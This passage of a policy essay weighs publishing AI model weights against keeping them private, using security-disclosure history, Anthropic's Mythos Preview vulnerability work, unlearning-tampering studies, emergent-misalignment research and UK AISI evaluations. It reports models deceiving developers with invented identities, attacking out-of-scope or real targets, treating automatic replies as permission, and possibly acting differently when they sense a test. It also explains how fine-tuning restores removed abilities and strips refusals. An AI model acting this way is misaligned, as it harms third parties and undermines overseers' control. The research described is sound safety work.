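They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse overall in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They called their analysis preliminary. They also advised researchers to judge a whole line of work, including the models likely to follow, because a harmless result can become dangerous after others improve it. For example, GPT-2's text was hard to steer towards a chosen subject, but later models had already begun to solve that problem.

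Their conclusion is more convincing for some dangers than for others. They were writing when fake voices and fake news were the main worries. A model that helps people make viruses resembles their biological example, where a fix may not exist. But a model that helps people break into computers threatens software, which is the easiest thing to repair according to their framework. For that danger, much depends on whether people can repair software as fast as models find flaws in it.

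### The case for applying the lesson to AI

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), of New York University, view the analogy more favourably and see three parallels between security and AI. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity” And What They Mean for Transparent AI*, they accept that secrecy can add some protection but object to relying on it, because long experience suggests that closed systems end up less robust.

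Security engineers write a threat model, which states which attacks a system should withstand, under what conditions, and which attacks it does not cover. Hall and colleagues think AI researchers have paid more attention to what their systems guarantee than to the limits of those guarantees. They want developers to describe the limits so completely that anyone who thinks of a new threat can look up whether the system is meant to handle it. For example, a developer might state that its model's refusals are meant to stop ordinary customers but not people who can fine-tune the model.

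Another parallel is that outside scrutiny helps find flaws. Software companies pay outsiders who report them, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology chooses new ciphers through competitions in which entrants must publish their designs. Security researchers won this acceptance only after years of legal threats. AI researchers now face similar obstacles. Many companies' terms of service forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and some researchers have had to remove parts of their findings before publishing.

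The last parallel is public trust. Most people cannot judge an encryption method or an AI model, and often they cannot avoid one, as when a welfare office uses an algorithm to decide their payments. They depend on specialists to check these systems, much as people crossing a bridge depend on engineering standards. Hall and colleagues think that companies have little incentive to allow such checks and that new laws could help.

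None of this requires a developer to publish its weights. It can share its threat model, accept reports of flaws that outsiders find through an API, and let inspectors work on its premises. Hall and colleagues describe their subject as transparency and say that their principles don't require anyone to disclose every detail of a system. They also note that there is little agreement about which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient.

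Hall and colleagues respond to the concern about misuse by drawing on old disputes about encrypted messaging and Tor, a network that hides who is visiting a website. Criminals use both, but security researchers overwhelmingly defended them because the same features protect dissidents, journalists and victims of abuse. Researchers also have to study such tools to understand the harm they can do. Hall and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning may help with AI, depending on the context. In the shorter conference version, they say only that the two debates have "limited parallels".

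The parallel is weakest for the most dangerous models. Encrypted messaging mainly protects its users, whereas a model that can break into computers gives its users power over other people. Nobody has found a way to make encryption protect dissidents without also protecting criminals. The developer of a closed model can at least try to keep criminals out by checking who its customers are and monitoring what they do. It will make mistakes, because finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it.

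Hall and colleagues also concede several differences between AI and other security-critical systems. A program is usually separate from the private data it handles, but a model's training data shapes everything it does, and its weights can reveal some of that data. This makes it less clear whom to tell about a flaw. If a model repeats private records, the person who discovers this might have to inform the developer, the owner of the records or the people described in them. Developers also face more complicated trade-offs between privacy and performance.

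The remaining difference concerns the measures developers use to train and control their models. Once people know what a system is measuring, they can aim for a good score without doing what the measure was meant to encourage. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel in security, where a system would become less useful simply because its owner explained it fully. They still favour openness about these measures because outsiders cannot properly understand a system without knowing them.

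The main case study, data anonymisation, shows both the strength and the limits of the analogy. Companies and public bodies once published "anonymised" records, including people's film-viewing histories, believing that nobody could identify the people in them. Researchers showed in the late 1990s and the 2000s that this belief was wrong. Their published attacks made organisations more careful and encouraged work on differential privacy, a mathematical method of limiting what a dataset reveals about any one person. Openness about the method of protection did a great deal of good, but nobody could take back the records that were already public.

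### Three secrets compared

Applying Shevlane and Dafoe's factors leads to different conclusions for three things that a software maker or AI developer might keep secret. The entries below are judgements rather than measurements, and they assume a closed model whose safeguards run on the developer's servers.

| Factor | A bug in a common software library | The design of a model's safeguards | The weights of a frontier model |
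|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because anyone who studies the library may find it | In part, by sending many requests and seeing which ones get through | Only if they can steal the weights, train a similar model or wait for someone else to publish one |
| Could they use it? | Yes, once someone writes code that exploits the bug | Only with access to the model, which the developer can withdraw | Yes, if they have the hardware |
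| Who would work on a fix? | The library's maintainers and other programmers | The developer and outside safety researchers | Many researchers, but mostly to improve later models or society's defences |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually a patch removes the bug | Often a partial one, such as retraining a filter | None that works on copies people already have |
| What does it cost to spread? | A moderate amount, because many users must install the patch | Little, because the developer can update its own servers | A great deal, because other people and institutions have to protect themselves |
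| What does this favour? | Telling the maintainers, then the public | Telling outside testers, then publishing most of the design | Restricting the weights while the model is seriously dangerous |

The most important difference between the bug and the weights is where the danger lies before disclosure. A bug is already present on every computer that runs the library. Hall and colleagues defend researchers who publish attacks on these grounds, arguing that the flaw itself makes a system vulnerable and that somebody else can find it. A secret model is not already on other people's computers, so if the developer keeps the weights private, people who cannot steal or reproduce them don't have the capability.

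This changes if a model is weak or if others have already published equally capable ones. Attackers would then gain little from the weights, and researchers would still benefit from studying them. The last column is therefore not a reason to keep every model closed.

### What Kerckhoffs's principle covers

A common reply to the charge of security through obscurity is that Kerckhoffs's principle applies to a model's safeguards but not to its weights. Kerckhoffs wanted messages to stay secret even if the enemy captured the cipher. On this view, the safeguards are like the cipher because they protect something else, while the weights are more like the message, because anyone who obtains them has the model's abilities without having to break any further protection.

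The principle is mostly good advice for safeguards. Attackers can open new accounts and try again, like the trespassers in Swire's example who learn where the pits are, so a filter that depends on keeping its rules secret won't work for long. If the developer explains the design, outsiders can look for gaps, and the developer can close them for all its customers at once.

But a filter is less dependable than a cipher, because nobody can count the ways to word a forbidden request as they can count a cipher's possible keys. An attacker with an exact copy of the filter could test millions of wordings in private, without risking the loss of an account. The problem Hall and colleagues describe with public measures also applies here.

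A developer can partly address this by treating some of the filter as a key. It could publish how it built the filter, what the filter should block and how well it performed in tests, but keep the filter's weights secret and retrain it regularly. Felten preferred secret keys because people can change them, and changing a filter costs far less than training a new frontier model. The protection is still weaker than a cipher's, because requests that get past the old filter may also get past the new one.

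The comparison between weights and messages is also flawed because a model's trained refusals are stored in its weights, so the file contains some of the protection as well as the thing to be protected. By Kerckhoffs's standard, trained refusals do not protect an open-weight model, because its users can remove them. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights should therefore ask what the model can do without its trained refusals.

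### If the weights leak

Critics of closed models can object that this reply misses Kerckhoffs's point. Someone who steals a closed model's weights can run it without the filters, account checks or request limits. A defence that fails when one file leaks seems to be exactly what Kerckhoffs warned against, whether the weights are more like a cipher or a message.

The objection is right that relying on secret weights is fragile. A cipher also fails if its key leaks, but its users can switch to a new key, and the old one will not decrypt later messages. A developer whose weights leak can train another model, but the stolen copy will still work as well as before.

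The lesson from software doesn't imply that a developer should publish its model. Kerckhoffs could tell armies to use a cipher that would remain secure even if the enemy captured the system. The equivalent for AI would be a model that is safe in anyone's hands. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is an attempt to build one, but so far it works only partly. If a model is dangerous without its safeguards, publishing it removes the protection of secrecy without adding a stronger one.

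We can write the disagreement as a comparison of expected harms. Let H be the harm that would follow if everyone had the weights, r the probability that they will leak anyway while the model is still dangerous, and G the harm that publication would prevent by leading to better defences. If we count only security and assume that a leak would do as much harm as publication, the expected harm is rH from withholding and H − G from publishing. Publishing is safer only if G is greater than (1 − r)H. With H at 100 units and a 30 per cent chance of a leak, publication would have to prevent more than 70 units of harm.

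A high chance of a leak therefore strengthens the case for publication, as the objection implies, but there must also be evidence that publication would produce useful defences. If a leak is likely and publication would improve defences only slightly, the developer has a dangerous model that it can neither keep secure nor safely publish, and it might have done better not to train it.

Kerckhoffs's advice can still guide a developer that keeps its weights private. The developer should expect to lose the secret eventually and use the time before then to reduce the harm that would follow. When the danger is hacking, that means fixing security flaws in other people's software before attackers have a similar model.

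### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to do this with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. The company gave about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff tested the model. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. Copies of the model then examined different files, starting with the highest rated. Each copy could run the program to test a suspected flaw before reporting it, and another copy judged whether the reported flaw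 was real and important.

Mythos Preview found several dozen problems in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The roughly 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total. In another test, the model turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to carry out an attack) 181 times. Anthropic's previous model had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for its limited release.

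Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. If criminals could do the same, the model would extend Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone to people with little skill. But the engineers worked at an AI company and probably knew more about using a model than most criminals do.

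Anthropic could disclose the flaws without releasing the model, Mythos Preview. It reported flaws to the people who maintain the software and planned to publish the details later, usually after 90 days or about 45 days after a patch. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers have patched it. People who install the patch are protected from that flaw even if an attacker later obtains Mythos Preview, and protecting them did not require publishing the model.

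Repairs have been much slower than discoveries. According to *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws in open-source software by 22 May, and maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic expected more patches because the 90 days had not yet passed, but some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 reports of all severities and 629 patches. Shevlane and Dafoe viewed software disclosure favourably on the assumption that repairs were quick and easy. That may still be true of a single flaw, but not when a few volunteers receive hundreds of reports.

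The backlog is a reason to restrict the model while people make repairs, as long as attackers don't already have something similar. David Lie and the security specialist Bruce Schneier questioned whether that condition holds in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge. What Comes Next May Push Us Beyond* (2026), an essay published in The Globe and Mail a week after the announcement. They note that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Aisle may have had an easier task, because confirming a flaw that someone has described is simpler than finding it in a large program. Anthropic itself expected models with similar skills to become more widely available soon.

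Lie and Schneier thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but complained that it had shown the public only its successes. Its experts had checked 198 of Mythos Preview's bug reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. That figure does not measure how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its results. Researchers had found that similar models that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in correct code. If Mythos Preview did this often, attackers and defenders would still need experts to sort through its output, and it would be less of a breakthrough than it seemed.

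Lie and Schneier also worried about software unlike the model's training data, such as the programs inside medical devices and industrial machinery. The model might do poorly on these by itself but well with help from a specialist, who could be an attacker. They therefore wanted researchers in many fields to have structured access, along with independent audits and published performance figures. They said this need not mean making such models widely available.

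Anthropic had anticipated part of the criticism. For each flaw it could not yet describe publicly, it published a hash of its report, which is a short string of characters calculated from the text. Nobody can practically work out the report from the hash, but changing the report changes the hash, so anyone can check that the report Anthropic later publishes is the same one. This proves that the company had the report when it said it did, but it doesn't show how many other reports were wrong.

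In May Anthropic released more figures. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated as high or critical severity. They found that 90.6 per cent were real but confirmed only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, still called it a big problem that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it. He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview found flaws better than other models did, but offered no data for this in the post. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had fixed more than ten times as many flaws while testing Mythos Preview as it had with an earlier Anthropic model.

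Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims against its public ledger of reported flaws. Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, did so in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, about five months after the project began. The ledger covered 2,736 of the 26,153 findings Anthropic claimed, and listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Among the flaws rated by both the model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Garrity also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, confirmed only one of five findings from Mythos Preview as a vulnerability.

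Garrity doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of the checked findings were real, partly because withdrawals outnumbered fixes. This is not strong evidence, since most of the reports were still waiting for a fix. Withdrawals made up about 9 per cent of the ledger, which would fit Anthropic's figure if they were all false alarms. The ledger does not show why Anthropic withdrew them, however, and the overrated severity of findings is a clearer problem.

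According to the dashboard, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November, and 94.2 per cent of them were real flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that this share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decided not to fix. It leaves out more than 31,000 findings that the firms had not reviewed, which may not be equally reliable. An outside team could get closer to the figure Lie and Schneier wanted by running the model on code in which programmers had already repaired known flaws, then counting how often it still reported them. The team would need only black-box access, which Anthropic could provide without giving anyone the weights.

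## What outside scientists find with the weights that they miss without them

An evaluator can find out how often a model reports nonexistent bugs just by reading its answers. It is much harder to tell from answers alone whether a model has lost a dangerous ability or has just stopped showing it. Researchers at first debated in theory how much deeper access would help with such questions, but since 2025 they have had some measurements.

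### What outputs cannot show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, reviewed what auditors can do with each kind of access. Publicly known outside audits of the leading closed models had relied mostly on the models' outputs. The team thought this was not enough, mainly because auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 different texts just 20 tokens long, so an evaluator has to guess which ones might cause trouble.

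Searches guided by gradients reduce the guesswork. They often produce text that looks like gibberish and that a person would be unlikely to think of.

Black-box evaluators also have trouble explaining what they see. If they reach a model and its filters through the same interface, they may not be able to tell which of them blocked a request. And a developer who learns the test questions can train the model to do well on them without correcting the underlying flaw.

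The review gives the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box evaluator could tell the model that the user is conservative or liberal and compare its answers. If the answers never differ, that is some evidence that the model doesn't pander, but another question might still reveal a difference. An evaluator with access to the model's activations could train a small program to infer the user's politics from them. If no such program succeeds, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, though a better program might have succeeded. Even if one does succeed, the model may not use that information in its answers. Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

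Black-box tests have advantages too. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they work on models of any design, and their results reflect how the system behaves in use. A flaw that appears only when someone alters a model's activations may never affect a customer. Casper and colleagues also concede that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks on language models. Their review shows that white-box access gives evaluators more tools, but it doesn't measure how much more evaluators find with them.

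The review does not make a case for publishing weights either. Evaluators with white-box access on the developer's machines can use every white-box technique in the review except copying the weights. One way to provide this access is to give evaluators a mock model and mock data, which they can inspect in full while they write their tests. The developer then runs the finished tests on the real model.

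### Knowledge that a model seems to have lost

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of testing on the same models. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that correctly answered 70 per cent of a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could be misused. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a finished model to lose particular knowledge and keep the rest. They saved eight versions from each method and added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

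They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the text the model received. The other six tampered with its activations or weights.

The unlearning method the team rated best cut the score from 70 to 26 per cent, about what guessing would get. The most successful input attack raised it only to 28 per cent, but the most successful tampering attack raised it to 66 per cent. A black-box evaluator would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, although a little fine-tuning could restore nearly all of it.

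The unlearned models had probably kept the knowledge and stopped using it, rather than learning it afresh during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step restored more than 25 percentage points. The models that O'Brien and colleagues had trained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning far better, even after thousands of steps.

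Someone who can tamper with a model will get more out of it than someone who can't, so the result matters most for models whose weights are public or might leak. But Che and colleagues also tested whether the developer of a closed model could use tampering to gauge the risk from prompts that nobody had thought of yet. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks worked at least as well as the best of five input attacks. Team members from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, then tried an input attack that they had kept secret from their co-authors. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models.

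Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might achieve, although the five exceptions show that it isn't a strict upper limit. If no prompt ever gets the best unlearned model above 28 per cent, a score of 66 per cent after fine-tuning greatly overstates the danger from customers who can only send it text.

All 65 models came from one small original, and successive versions made with the same method are bound to resemble each other, so the 65 amount to much less than 65 separate tests. The team also attacked nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Tampering defeated every defence, but with only nine models the team could not tell whether the success of tampering predicted the success of input attacks.

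Evaluators can use the most effective attack, fine-tuning, without holding the weights. The AL2 access that Charnock and colleagues propose would be enough, as long as the developer accepted harmful training examples. And publishing weights doesn't guarantee that anybody runs the test in time. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing before it published Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

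### A discovery made through a fine-tuning service

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to coding, its answers sometimes expressed a desire to kill people or take over the world. The researchers called this broad effect of narrow training emergent misalignment.

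OpenAI keeps GPT-4o's weights private, so the team trained the model through the company's fine-tuning service. The service let them choose the training examples and question the model afterwards, as their experiment required. The discovery took more than chat access, but it didn't require OpenAI to publish the weights.

The first measurements were rough. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known result came from eight questions Betley's team had picked because the answers were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers to these about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance.

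OpenAI's own researchers then looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They could use versions of the models that customers never see, including a GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. After both were trained on bad advice, this version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so damaged refusals could not be the main explanation. The researchers also rewarded another model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers and read the reasoning it wrote before answering. It sometimes described itself as playing a character, such as a "bad boy".

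To look inside GPT-4o, the team trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, and people can often recognise what it represents from the texts that activate it most. The search for the relevant features had four steps:

1. The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and recorded how active each of 2.1 million features was.
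2. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model while it answered, which is called steering. If h is the list of activations and d the feature's direction, the model continues with h + αd, where α sets the strength.
4. They kept the ten features that did most to make the model malicious without making it incoherent, and studied the texts that activated them.

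One feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Adding it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. This is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the feature and saw the behaviour change. They could sometimes also use the feature to detect a misaligned model before its answers showed the problem. But fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples after the training on insecure code suppressed the misalignment completely, and this fix didn't require access to the model's internals.

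### What open weights added

Outsiders could not check the OpenAI team's analysis on GPT-4o itself, but they could repeat it on open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, using four models from three families and sparse autoencoders that other researchers had published. They fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. All four became misaligned, giving malicious answers between 17 and 35 per cent of the time.

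The researchers then steered each original model with about 30 features that had become more active and seemed relevant. About a fifth of these induced misalignment. One feature in Google's Gemma 3, which normally responds to people asking for an "evil" or "uncensored" assistant, produced malicious answers 62 per cent of the time. Randomly chosen features hardly ever did this. The OpenAI result therefore extends beyond one company's model, which nobody could have shown from GPT-4o alone.

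Schreiber and Goldstein, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code to find out when misalignment starts. They judged more than a million answers. Misalignment appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it consistently when the team repeated the training.

With the open models, the team could save a copy after every few training steps and test each one. On average, the models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs that went wrong, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. The team couldn't save such copies of GPT-4o, so they could only change the settings and examine the finished model. They found that learning in much smaller steps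 removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

The two studies seem to disagree, since Vetter's team produced misalignment in models with 7 to 27 billion weights and Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent effect below 200 billion. The training data probably explains much of the difference. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which bad medical and security advice had stronger effects than insecure code. The teams also used different questions and definitions of misalignment. Because both worked on open models, anyone with enough computing power can investigate the disagreement by running one team's test on the other's models.

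A company's fine-tuning service is less reliable for this sort of checking. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested defences on two open models and on GPT-4.1, which it describes as the largest frontier model that outsiders could fine-tune through OpenAI's public service. The GPT-4.1 version dated from April 2025, more than a year before the study came out, and OpenAI could retire it at any time.

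### Testing GPT-6 Astra with its filters off

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested whether the model would stay within its instructions during a simulated security exercise that touched no real systems. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters meant to block hacking, would have interfered, so AISI ran the test with them switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which someone plants malicious code in software that other programs depend on. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed one in 6.3 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

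Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI then tightened the rules to limit the exercise to local systems named on a list, but the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

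AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation for this, because an ordinary customer would have run into the filters. It also needed to read the model's reasoning, which showed that Astra sometimes recognised that an action was out of scope and took it anyway. But AISI could learn all of this by setting tasks and reading what the model wrote and did. Publishing the weights would have let more people run such tests, but AISI didn't need that to get its result before release.

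AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. White-box access might help, because an evaluator could look for a feature that becomes active when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress it by steering, and see whether the attacks become more or less common. This would require more than switching off the filters, but the evaluator could do it on OpenAI's servers.

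In December AISI published a test of what such models can do when told to carry out an attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run. AISI again tested the models with their safeguards disabled. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test therefore shows that the models have considerable hacking ability, but not that they could break into any well-defended company.

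### How much more do many teams find?

Supporters of publication can accept all of this and still object that AISI is only one team. Open-source programmers expect many people to find flaws that a few would miss. They are right when teams work independently and each has some chance of finding the flaw. If that chance is p for each team, the probability that at least one of n teams finds the flaw is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 10 per cent, three teams have a 27 per cent chance and twenty have an 88 per cent chance.

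The formula assumes that each team succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance that every team has the same blind spot, perhaps because they all use the same test questions. If they don't have it, each has a 20 per cent chance of finding the flaw, so a single team's overall chance is still 10 per cent. Twenty teams together now have a 49 per cent chance of finding it, and adding more teams can't raise that above 50 per cent.

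Adding teams also doesn't help if their access makes the discovery impossible, since p is then zero and the formula gives zero for any n. A thousand people with only chat access could not have discovered that training GPT-4o on insecure code makes it malicious, because none of them could fine-tune it.

| Invented case | Three teams | Twenty teams |
|---|---|---|
| Each team has an independent 10% chance | 27% | 88% |
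| Each has a 10% chance overall, but all may share a blind spot | 24% | 49% |
| The teams' access rules out finding the flaw | 0% | 0% |
| Deeper access gives each an independent 50% chance | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| The flaw is obscure, and each has a 5% chance even with deep access | 14% | 64% |

If deeper access raised each team's chance of finding a flaw from 10 to 50 per cent, three vetted teams would do about as well as twenty teams with shallow access. Publication would give all twenty teams deep access, but this adds little when a flaw is fairly easy to find with the right tools. It helps much more when the flaw is obscure, so the best security argument for publication is about rare and unexpected flaws. That argument still depends on twenty competent teams looking, which publication doesn't guarantee, as Heartbleed showed.

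There are signs that AI evaluators share blind spots. Che and colleagues analysed how well their 11 attacks worked on the 65 models and found that three patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation. Many of the attacks evidently exploited related weaknesses, so a model that resisted one would probably resist several others, and the 11 attacks together tested less than 11 independent ones would have.

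Research on emergent misalignment has a similar problem. The OpenAI team and Vetter's team both compared activations on 44 questions from Betley's team, so both comparisons would miss any feature that those questions don't activate. Vetter's team also reports that three of the four features it found in Llama matched ones that earlier researchers had found with a different selection method. This is reassuring, but both groups used the same published autoencoder and could find only features that it had learned to separate. Schreiber and Goldstein reduced their dependence on earlier work by writing 240 new prompts.

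Publishing the weights could reduce or worsen the blind spots that evaluators share. It lets in people with unusual ideas whom no developer would have thought to invite, but it also encourages everyone to use the same convenient tools. A developer that picks its evaluators could choose teams with different methods, but it could also choose teams unlikely to embarrass it.

### What the weights leave out

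A complete copy of a model's weights doesn't include its training data. Vetter and colleagues wanted to find the source of the misaligned features, but the training data for their four models was not public, so they searched a million documents from an open collection of web text instead. The features responded to stories about villains and domination. The models may have learned the features from similar stories, but the team couldn't confirm that the models had been trained on these particular ones. OpenAI's researchers were less limited because they could train their autoencoder on some of GPT-4o's training data.

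Some problems are also much easier to find in the data than in the model. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training sets and found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Evaluators may need to know whether the test questions were in the training data, because a model trained on them could have memorised the answers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers who filter their training data share an estimate of how much dangerous material got past the filter.

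The weights contain no record of what the model has done, either. In 2026 AISI discovered that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, which used several models. Of the 19 unauthorised actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. An outsider with the weights of Mythos 5 could have run new tests, but would have needed the records to find out what the agents had already done. Such records also help evaluators decide what to test next, as do internal reports of what the company has already tried. After the Astra test, AISI called information from earlier incidents "a valuable tool for assessing model behaviour", although it warned that evaluators must also look for failures that no earlier model has shown.

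The product customers use also includes standing instructions, filters, tools and a program that lets the model carry out long tasks. Charnock and colleagues point out that this program, often called scaffolding, can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same. If OpenAI published only Astra's weights, outsiders could study the model's tendency to attack other people's software, but not how often the company's filters would catch such attacks. AISI's test has the same gap because it ran with the filters off. To judge the product, an evaluator would have to repeat the test with them on.

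Finally, outside scientists need computers that can run the models. At two bytes per weight, the 8-billion-weight model that Che's team used takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a single specialised chip. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the two open models in which Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found misalignment, has 671 billion weights and takes up about 1,340 gigabytes, so holding it in memory would require 17 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Storing the weights less precisely reduces the number of chips, but running and fine-tuning the model need extra memory. Long tests add to the cost, and AISI reported in 2026 that agents' measured abilities change when evaluators let them use more computing power. An academic group that can only afford to study small models could run the insecure-code experiment correctly, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that large models don't have the problem either.

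## How much protection withholding the weights gives

Publishing a model's weights reduces safety only to the extent that keeping them private would have prevented harm. Secrecy prevents almost no harm if people can already download an equally dangerous model, or if the model gives criminals no real help. Where secrecy does prevent harm, it works only until someone publishes a similar model or steals this one.

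### Comparing a release with what people already have

Early studies of open models often showed that a model could do something dangerous without checking whether people could already do it some other way. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed measuring marginal risk instead. This is the harm that open models add beyond what people could do with closed models or older technology, such as a search engine. An open model that explains something about a pathogen adds little if Wikipedia explains it too. Their test has six steps:

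1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to anything new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

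The team applied the test to seven earlier studies, each about a different kind of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. Those six could still be right, but they were not enough by themselves to show that open models had made anything worse. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

The test's results differed by type of harm. Hackers had long had free tools for finding software flaws, defenders could use the same tools, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models. People had also used Photoshop for years to make sexual images of real people, but an open image generator lets someone fine-tune a model on a particular person and pass the result to users with no skill, and this had already hurt real victims. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with a closed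 Microsoft model in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* Microsoft quickly fixed the model when people used it to make nude images of the singer Taylor Swift, but nobody can fix copies of an open model that way.

Kapoor and colleagues also warned against assuming that a closed release is safe. A closed model with poor API safeguards may allow much of the same misuse, so an analyst has to know how well those safeguards work to judge how much risk publishing the weights adds.

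The 2024 review by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, used the same idea and reached a position similar to Brooks's. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence could not establish either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. On chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, NTIA's *Public Safety* stated that no current model, open or closed, gave more help than information on the internet. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting them later.

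NTIA admitted that its review gave little insight into future releases and that evidence of danger might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. The marginal-risk test has the same weakness unless evaluators can estimate the added harm beforehand.

Later evidence on hacking has weakened some assumptions made in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not change the balance dramatically. NTIA thought that hackers might not bother to replace the tools they had. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, reports on its page *Open-weight models* that in October 2026 the open model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The attacks covered six Firefox releases and cost roughly $1,000 each. This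 was research, so it doesn't show how often criminals do the same, but it makes it hard to argue that open models merely repeat what older tools could do.

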